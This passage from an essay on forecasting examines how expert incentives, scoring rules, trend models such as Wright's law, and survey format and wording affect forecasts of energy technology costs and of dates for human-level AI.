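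Researchers applying for grants face a milder version of the founder's problem. A funder may lose interest if they say a reactor is sixty years away, but if they say three years, somebody will check the forecast before their next application. A forecast of twenty years avoids both problems, whether or not anyone chooses it for that reason.

Specialists can be too optimistic without any such calculation. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (2004), Tichy studied experts' answers to an Austrian Delphi survey on technology. Those who rated their own expertise highest were the most optimistic, and experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributed this to their involvement in the field and to underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to use it. Optimistic people may also be more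 likely to enter a field. But some experts, such as Go programmers and protein specialists, were too pessimistic.

Critics also have reputations to protect. A commentator known for saying that self-driving cars are far away will lose more by admitting that they have arrived than someone who never took a position. A critic can also win attention by being the only person to correctly predict a failure, just as a promoter can by correctly predicting a success. Paid promoters are easier to spot because their financial interests are often public.

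We can't infer what someone believes from their incentives, though, and over time people can come to believe what they have an incentive to say. *Deliberation and confidence change* cites evidence from Schwardmann and colleagues that people who publicly endorse a claim become more confident that it is true. Their experiments took place at debating competitions where organisers randomly assigned each debater a side. Similarly, a founder who has pitched the same date to fifty investors may well have come to believe it.

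### What bets, scores and anonymity can reveal

A good scoring rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but says q, and pays a penalty equal to the square of the difference between q and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The average penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if q equals p. A founder who believes the probability is 20% but reports 60% adds 0.16 to the average penalty. If a full point costs $1,000, this exaggeration costs $160. That wouldn't deter a founder trying to raise $100 million, so scoring rules reveal beliefs only when forecasters have little else at stake.

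Publishing everyone's scores is more useful than giving prizes to the top of a leaderboard, because such prizes give forecasters an incentive to take an extreme position and hope it proves right. The AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting rapid progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its own staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who had forecast AI's progress in 2025. All three did worst where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

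A forecast for 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a basic mismatch between forecasting tournaments and long-run risks. The 2022 tournament therefore also rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Those predictions can be checked immediately, but someone who makes them well may know what other people think without being good at forecasting the future.

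Declining a long-term bet on a forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster is insincere. Someone who gives a technology a 60% chance of arriving within ten years should expect an even-money bet on it to gain 20% of the stake. Over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, and many savings accounts pay more. Declining an even-money bet that resolves in six months, on something the forecaster has just called nearly certain, is much stronger evidence.

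Anonymous surveys are a simpler and more direct way to separate what forecasters say from what they think. Suppose a group of founders publicly predicts that their plants will open in 2030 on average, but gives an average of 2036 in an anonymous survey. If the plants open in 2042, six of the twelve years of error come from the gap between the founders' public and anonymous forecasts, and the other six come from their beliefs. Bad luck could also explain those last six years if all the plants relied on the same technology.

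Anonymous forecasters have less reason to exaggerate, but they also have less reason to be careful, and readers can't check their records. The Philadelphia survey gives each forecaster an identification number, so economists can follow one person's revisions for years without knowing who that person is.

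## Do trend models revise better than experts?

Someone who forecasts with a fixed formula has less room to slant the forecast for investors or colleagues, and must update it whenever the data change. Energy costs are a good test of whether this helps, because researchers have surveyed specialists about the future cost of wind, solar and nuclear power, fitted formulas to the same technologies, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs.

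### Two formulas for falling costs

In the simpler formula, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Forecasters call this Moore's law, after the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In the other formula, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft.

Suppose a battery costs $100, its cost falls by 20% with each doubling, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Ten years contain five doublings:

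$100 × 0.8⁵ ≈ $33

That is a fall of 10.6% a year, so a forecaster using the yearly formula would also forecast $33. The formulas give different answers only if the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production now doubles every five years, Wright's law gives $100 × 0.8², or $64, while the yearly formula still gives $33.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best. The yearly formula, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most improving technologies has grown fairly steadily.

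How much of a fall in costs comes from increased production, rather than general improvement over time, matters to a government that hopes to make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, describe a study of American weapons production in the Second World War, when the government ordered tanks because it needed them, whatever they cost. Roughly half of the fall in costs came from producing more, and the other half from general improvement over time.

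### How a formula revises

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) starts each forecast from the latest cost and estimates the rate of improvement from recent years. A surprising result therefore changes both the starting point and the estimated rate.

If a technology costs $100 and has become 10% cheaper in each of the last five years, extending that trend gives a forecast of $35 in ten years. If the cost then falls 30% the next year, to $70, restarting from there at the same 10% rate lowers the forecast for the original date to $27. Re-estimating the rate from the latest five years raises it to 14.4%, which lowers the forecast to $17.

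The second change may be an overreaction. Five years later, the exceptional year will drop out of the calculation, and if the other years are normal, the rate will return to 10%. That reversal is predictable, so the forecasts violate the martingale property. Lafond and colleagues used only five yearly changes to make as many test forecasts as possible. Way and colleagues used all the earlier data, so no year drops out.

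Formulas can also lead to underreaction. In Way and colleagues' model, about a fifth of one year's surprise recurs in the next, so costs that fall unexpectedly fast tend to fall a little faster than usual the following year too. A forecaster who ignores this will revise too little.

The main advantage of these methods is that they come with error ranges. For the yearly formula, the expected squared error (measured on the logarithm of cost) is:

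K² × (h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes. The first term in the brackets covers future surprises and the second covers uncertainty about the rate. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from uncertainty about the rate. With twenty past changes, the terms are 10 and 5.

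In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used ranges of this kind to put the forecast errors for many technologies on a common scale. Way and colleagues report testing about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each made using only the cost data available at the time. The errors closely matched the predicted ranges for forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Wright's law had an unfair advantage in these tests because Lafond and colleagues supplied the true later production figures, which no forecaster would have known. But the yearly formula doesn't use those figures and performed about as well, so the advantage probably doesn't explain much of the success.

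### Formulas against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct comparison. It compares forecasts made in various past years with actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and the others came from four models based on the two formulas. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

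A technology's 2019 cost should fall outside a good forecaster's 5th to 95th percentile range about one time in ten. The actual costs fell outside the experts' ranges much more often than outside the models'. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both methods underestimated progress, though. Their median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces probably changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

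Adding judgement to a formula can make its forecasts worse. Many large models of the economy and climate use Wright's law for solar power, but their builders also set a minimum cost and a limit on how quickly countries could install panels, because without such limits the models can project implausibly fast growth. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 of these models' projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that is a fall of about 80%, compared with a projected 23%.

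The modellers, who call their results projections rather than forecasts, were also slow to revise them. Some projections published in 2018 still started from 2010, although at the average rate of decline, the cost of solar would have fallen by about 70% between those years. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Social pressure may have contributed. "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast.

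### What the wind experts changed

Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led two surveys of wind-energy experts, five years apart. In the first, in 2015, 163 experts gave as their best guess that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind power (Berkeley Lab, 2016).

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that wind energy costs fell by 28% to 36% onshore and 28% to 49% offshore between 2014 and 2019. In those five years, costs fell about as much as the experts had expected in sixteen, and they dropped below the level that the median expert had given only a 10% chance of beating.

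Low interest rates and cheap steel helped lower costs, and the survey had told experts to ignore such changes. But Wiser and colleagues estimate that these explain only a modest part of the gap between forecast and actual costs, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Auctions may also have pushed prices down more than experts expected, and turbines grew faster than expected. By 2019, turbines had already achieved 44% to 48% of the growth in capacity that experts had predicted by 2030.

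The onshore forecast was still reasonable in 2015, because it matched the historical rate of improvement. A forecaster who applied Wright's law would have missed by about as much. Offshore, the experts correctly predicted that costs would fall, whereas a trend model would probably have predicted further increases, because some studies showed costs rising substantially from 2000 to 2014.

When 140 experts answered the second survey in 2020, their cost forecasts for 2050 were 43% lower than in the first survey for onshore wind and 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. Nearly all of the change came from a lower starting point. The smallest fall experts expected by 2050 for any type of wind power rose from 35% over 36 years to 37% over 31 years. This raised the expected yearly fall only from 1.2% to 1.5%, although onshore costs had just fallen by 6% to 9% a year.

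The rates per doubling of installed capacity show the same thing:

| Period | Onshore | Offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run history | 10–20% | Costs rose from 2000 to 2014 |
| 2014 to 2019 | 35–46% | 14–33% |
| 2019 to 2035, implied by the 2020 survey | 13% | 14% |

Should the experts have raised the rate further? Suppose a forecaster in 2020 believed that onshore wind becomes 15% cheaper with each doubling, give or take 5 points, and thought that a recent rate of 40% could differ from the long-run rate by about 15 points. The recent rate would then deserve a weight of:

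5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.1

The forecaster should raise the rate from 15% to 17.5%. After two more doublings, a cost forecast based on the experts' 13% would be about 11% higher than this forecaster's. These uncertainties are guesses, but they suggest that the experts corrected the starting point properly and the rate slightly too little. A formula fitted only to 2014–2019 would have overcorrected greatly, predicting that onshore costs would fall by about 90% by 2050.

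The 2015 survey may have anchored experts by showing them a default figure for the current cost, which they could leave unchanged. In 2020, they had to supply their own figure. The more accurate experts in the 2015 survey were more optimistic and left a wider gap between their median and low-cost forecasts.

### Where trends fail

A formula can't anticipate a trend suddenly steepening, as onshore wind's did after 2014. Once that has happened, the forecaster has to decide whether the change will last. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test suggesting that the cost of space launches has fallen faster with experience since 2010. In its main scenario, the cost of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, partly because the amount launched keeps growing at its 2010–2025 rate.

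Costs can also rise, as solar costs did in the mid-2000s and again in the early 2020s, when the materials for panels became scarce. Way and colleagues' ranges allow for setbacks like these. Nuclear power costs, however, have risen over decades, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years. BIEE's *Predicting Future Electricity Generating Costs* describes a UK Energy Research Centre report on why British generating costs kept rising when forecasters had expected otherwise.

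Some technologies may reach a minimum cost because of scarce materials or physical limits. Gambhir thinks this is possible for solar and wind. But the minimum is hard to predict, and the cost of solar has already fallen below several that modellers had set.

Trend models need past costs, which fusion power lacks because nobody has sold electricity from a fusion plant. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a compromise for new technologies. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project needs customising, which they can assess today, instead of predicting a price decades ahead. Researchers then project costs from the rates at which similar technologies improved. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual ones by 83% to 100%.

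### Which trend, and from when?

Trend models still require judgement, because the forecaster has to choose which data series to use. Way and colleagues combine onshore and offshore wind because the same manufacturers build both and learn from each. That is sensible, but a forecaster who separated them in 2014 would have found one trend falling and the other rising.

The starting year can matter even more. Suppose the cost of offshore wind rose by half from 2000 to 2014, then fell by 40% by 2019. Measured from 2000, it fell by an average of 0.6% a year, which implies a further fall of about 5% over the next decade. Measured from 2014, it fell by 9.7% a year, which implies a further fall of 64%. Someone who wants a particular answer can choose the year that gives it and present the result as what the data show.

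Progress in computer Go was uneven too, with a burst after about 2005, but the long-run average gave roughly the right date. AI forecasters also have to choose between faster recent trends and slower long-run ones.

A forecaster who has settled on a data series and a rate of improvement still has choices to make. For electrolysers, *The structure of technological learning* finds that projections can differ materially at the same rate, depending on whether experience in one region or with one design also lowers costs for other regions or designs. A forecaster using Wright's law must also forecast production, which usually follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

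### Better forecasts or better revisions?

Meng and colleagues show that the models were more accurate than the experts about 2019. This doesn't show that the models revised better, since starting with a better rate can also make a forecast more accurate. To test revision, researchers would need a series of forecasts from each expert and each model, so they could check whether one revision predicts the next. The tests that Way and colleagues describe measure the size of the errors instead.

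The wind surveys are more informative about revision, although they compare two panels and can't show how each expert's forecasts changed. They suggest that experts readily accept a new cost but doubt that a new rate of change will last. With only five years of data, that doubt is mostly reasonable.

The delay between surveys was easier to avoid. The 2015 forecasts implied that onshore costs would fall by about 8% by 2019. A reader who kept the experts' expected rates of decline but started from the actual 2019 cost would have lowered the 2050 forecast by 22% to 30%. That is more than half of the 43% revision in the second survey, and the only new data needed were the published costs.

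## How much of an apparent update comes from the question?

The two wind surveys asked about current costs in different ways, which might explain part of the change between them. This problem is much bigger in surveys about AI. In 2023, researchers got dates that differed by a factor of two when they asked about the same event in two formats, and dates 69 years apart when they described almost the same event in two ways.

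### Two ways to ask for the same forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes a survey that 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent received one of two formats, chosen at random, for the whole questionnaire.

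In the fixed-years format, respondents estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any processing:

| Format | Earliest point | Middle point | Latest point |
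|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |

If respondents had settled forecasts, these rows would agree. Half of the people in the fixed-probabilities group said the chance would reach 50% within 20 years. Anyone who thinks so should also give at least 50% when asked about 20 years, so the other group's median for 20 years should have been about 50%, but it was 30%. More than 1,700 people answered the HLMI question and were randomly assigned a format, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain this gap.

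The same thing happened with individual jobs. When researchers asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When they asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% of respondents named 2043 or later.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, they estimated that the fixed-probabilities format shortened the expected wait by 57%, which would turn a 40-year forecast into a 17-year one. Format was the only significant predictor of the expected wait in their full model.

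Anchoring is one possible cause. Someone asked for a probability may start near zero and work upwards, while someone asked for a date may start from today and work outwards. If they stop too soon, the probability will be too low and the date too early. Researchers could test this by asking about different numbers of years ahead, such as 20, 50 and 100, and seeing whether the answers change.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in their preprint, and they give the two formats equal weight. They calculate that the fixed-years group expected to wait 34 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, the fixed-probabilities group 17, and everyone together 24. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two quite different answers.

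### Every task or every occupation

The description of the event mattered even more than the format. The researchers also asked 774 respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, FAOL had a 50% chance of happening by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

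An occupation is made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

Some of the gap might arise because only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference can't explain much of it by itself. In the fixed-years format, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, which is about 35% of the HLMI figure. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think that there was roughly a 65% chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years, and that any such disruption would rule out FAOL by then.

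Grace and colleagues suggest two other differences in meaning, based on their experience testing the questions. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

The order of the questions could also have led respondents to give later dates for FAOL. They first estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, most often one in computing and mathematics. FAOL depends on the hardest occupation, which they had just been thinking about. The questionnaire didn't ask anyone to name the hardest task, which is what HLMI depends on.

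Many respondents probably didn't already have a date in mind. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, and the researchers estimated that the questionnaire took about 16 minutes. People who make up a forecast on the spot are likely to rely on details in the question, such as a list of years or a difficult job. This would also explain the gap between the formats, which can't come from differences in meaning because both formats defined HLMI in the same words.

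A third method gave a date closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL one. The researchers asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. If someone thinks their area has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, but each projection covered only one area of AI, and mastering every area should take longer.

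Researchers could test how much each difference matters by asking some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions about jobs, and asking others the FAOL question with an added instruction to assume no disruption. Until then, I wouldn't treat either 2047 or 2116 as what AI researchers really think.

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

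### Turning the answers into one date

Analysts also have to combine the answers, and they can't simply average the dates. Some respondents wrote "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. As a result, the average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time. They then averaged the probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

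Adamczewski tested both steps. The original curves were gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't match all three of a person's answers. Some fitted badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But the overall result barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

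The choice between mean and median made much more difference. Suppose five experts give a technology a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. For 2100, they say 10%, 60%, 90%, 95% and 100%, so the mean is 71% and the median is 90%. The median starts lower and ends higher because it isn't affected by how extreme the outlying answers are. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question examined, including HLMI and FAOL.

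Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses medians and flexible curves. It also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight, as two wordings of one question:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

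(Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The new analysis puts the 50% date 26 years later than the HLMI result alone did, although no respondent had answered again. The later date isn't necessarily better. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that medians are better than means. The recommended summary gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and shows how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

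A shift of one or two years between surveys could easily come from small choices in the analysis. Minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved the HLMI date in the 2022 survey from 2059 to 2060. The 2016 answers give 2061 if analysts average the probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define people's curves.

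### An update in which nobody changes their mind

Suppose every expert says a technology has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked for a date, but gives answers that put the 50% point at 40 years when asked for probabilities. For simplicity, assume both curves have a constant hazard rate. The chance that the technology has not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/20) in the date format and 2^(−t/40) in the probability format.

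In the first wave, a quarter of the experts get the fixed-probabilities format and three-quarters get the fixed-years format. The average probability reaches 50% when:

0.25 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.75 × 2^(−t/40) = 0.5

The solution is about 33 years. The researchers run a second wave the next day with the proportions of the two question formats reversed, and the answer falls to 23 years. A newspaper could report that experts had brought their forecast forward by ten years overnight, though each expert would still have given the same answer to either format.

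If a third wave went back to the original mix, the date would return to 33 years. An analyst who knew only the three dates might conclude that the experts had overreacted.

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys used both formats, and an even split protects against this problem. It can still arise when someone compares surveys by different organisations. In the example, a survey with an even split would give 28 years and one that used only the fixed-probabilities format would give 20, so a reader who put the two on one graph would see an eight-year update.

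### Forecasting a vote instead of an outcome

A question can also produce misleading updates if people disagree about what the answer means. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organisations.

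One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists to forecast what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) initially reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

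Critics objected that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks that 85% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario if progress really is rapid, and that 15% will choose it even if progress is slower. The share she should expect, on average, is:

0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 15% = 22%

She could reasonably answer 22%, more than twice her own probability. She could also answer 15%, the share she thinks most likely. Or she could misread the question as asking for her own probability and answer 10%. At least one panellist later said he had misread it this way.

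The critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included substantial progress, such as household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less still had to pick the best match of the three, so choosing the slow scenario didn't mean expecting everything in it.

The Institute reasonably asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. It accepted the criticism of its wording, though, and by early December 2025 it had corrected the paper to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute maintained that the mistake had little effect on its main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions.

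The correction fixed the description, but it couldn't show what probabilities the experts would have given if asked directly. A change in this answer would also be hard to interpret. If the average rose from 23% to 35%, the experts might have become more confident about AI, changed their opinion of their fellow panellists, or understood the question better the second time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later, clearer question, in which panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a probability, although panellists were still forecasting other people's judgement.

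Its headline date also needs care because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. Comparing the 2050 date with an unconditional one from another survey would therefore introduce an error of about seven years, even if no one had changed their mind.

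### What two survey waves must keep the same

Before treating a difference between two waves as a change in belief, an analyst should check five things:

| Keep the same | How a change could look like an update |
|---|---|
| People | In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Recruiting more of them would bring the date forward. |
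| Wording | Adding questions about difficult jobs, or an assumption that science continues undisturbed, could move the date. |
| Definition | In 2019, most respondents forecast machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The 2016 and 2023 definitions required every task. |
| Format | In 2023, the fixed-probabilities format halved the expected wait for HLMI. |
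| Aggregation | The 2016 answers give either 2058 or 2061, depending on the method. |

Even identical wording can refer to different events in different surveys. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the 2016 survey but by 2042 in the 2022 survey. Someone who in both years gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2036 and a 45% chance by 2042 would have answered 30% in 2016 and 45% in 2022 without changing their forecast. An analyst has to convert the answers to the same calendar year before comparing them.

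The panel's question about AI's effect on society comes close to meeting all five conditions. In 2025 and again nine months later, panellists forecast AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, but because the people and the question were the same, they are much better evidence of revised beliefs than a comparison of two separate samples. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

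Few surveys of AI researchers can follow the same people over time, although Zhang and colleagues recontacted some of the 2016 respondents and asked them the original question. An easier check is to compare answers within one question format. When Grace and colleagues did this for the fixed-probabilities format, they found that the HLMI date still moved significantly earlier between 2022 and 2023, so a different mix of formats can't explain the shift.

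## How have expected dates for human-level AI moved?

AI researchers have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. The dates moved later when the first predictions failed, hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and then moved much earlier. Several professional AI forecasters changed direction more often, postponing their dates in 2025 and bringing them forward again in 2026.

### Early optimism and a long silence

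Some of AI's founders thought a human-level machine might take only a couple of decades to build. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of their predictions back to the original documents in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would be designing their own successors by 1978. By 1970 he guessed that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years.

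Good's wait had grown from 16 years to 24 while eight years passed. A forecaster who assumed an unknown constant hazard rate would have announced exactly the same change, so the slip doesn't show that he updated badly. (He didn't explain it that way, and the match may be a coincidence.)

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the optimism of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other serious errors.

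A 1972 survey, which Donald Michie reported in 1973, is a better guide to early expectations than famous quotations. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50, so most expected it after 1992.

Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A collection of 65 published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, and he knew of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005. Experts who did give forecasts could be very cautious, as when John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years".

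Avoiding the subject is a kind of update that nobody can measure, and it means the published forecasts come from people who still want to name dates. In the same collection, 18 forecasts came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from one man's series of interviews.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used an overlapping collection of predictions to test the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, which they call weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. It is weaker evidence that experts fail to learn, because two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and because the expected wait would stay the same each year if AI had a known, constant chance of arriving. The experts' disagreement is more worrying, since their dates were often fifty years apart.

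### The surveys since 2016

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey, first published in 2014, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dates fell between 2035 and 2050 in most earlier surveys and between 2040 and 2070 in most surveys since 2016.

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of similar surveys. These are its 50% dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation:

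| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which indicates that the latest change was toward earlier dates but not how large it was.

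Researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. If they assumed a known, constant yearly chance of HLMI, six years without it would have moved the date to 2067, so keeping it at 2060 means they raised that chance from about 1.5% to 1.8%. If they had a bell curve in mind, those six years would have moved the date less, and they might not have raised their estimate of the chance at all. Over the same period, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later, and news about AI can hardly explain both changes.

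The median forecast for HLMI then moved 13 years closer in a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. This need not be an overreaction, because a distant median can move a long way on modest evidence. A researcher in 2022 might have been unsure whether AI was on a fast path, with a median wait of 12 years, or a slow one, with a median wait of 60. Giving the fast path a 27% chance makes the overall median 38 years. Lowering that median to 24 years in 2023 means raising the 27% to 51%, which takes evidence about three times as likely on the fast path as on the slow one. Someone who had doubted that chatbots could become so capable so soon might reasonably have treated the year's news as evidence of that strength.

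Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 32 tasks, such as writing a hit song or folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The difference is smaller when measured as a percentage of the remaining wait. If a task was ten years away in 2022 and its expected date then moved one year earlier, it was eight years away in 2023. That wait is 20% shorter, compared with 37% for HLMI.

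### The same people, asked twice

Each of those surveys questioned a new sample. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 replies to earlier answers. These 49 people put HLMI at 2062 in 2016 and at 2076 in 2019, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 14-year shift barely appears when the full 2016 sample is compared with new respondents in 2019. The 2016 respondents gave a date of 2058, and the new respondents gave 2060 by the same method of calculation, although their question described a slightly less demanding event. Taken at face value, the shift is also too large to be explained by the passage of time alone. About three and a third years had passed between the surveys. Even if forecasters had assumed that human-level AI would arrive at a constant but unknown rate, that wait would have moved their date by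 less than seven years.

Meanwhile, the expected dates for some narrower achievements moved much earlier. In 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 the date was 2034. Researchers can change their minds about language without changing their date for human-level AI if they think the obstacles to it are in other areas. They might also never have connected the two questions.

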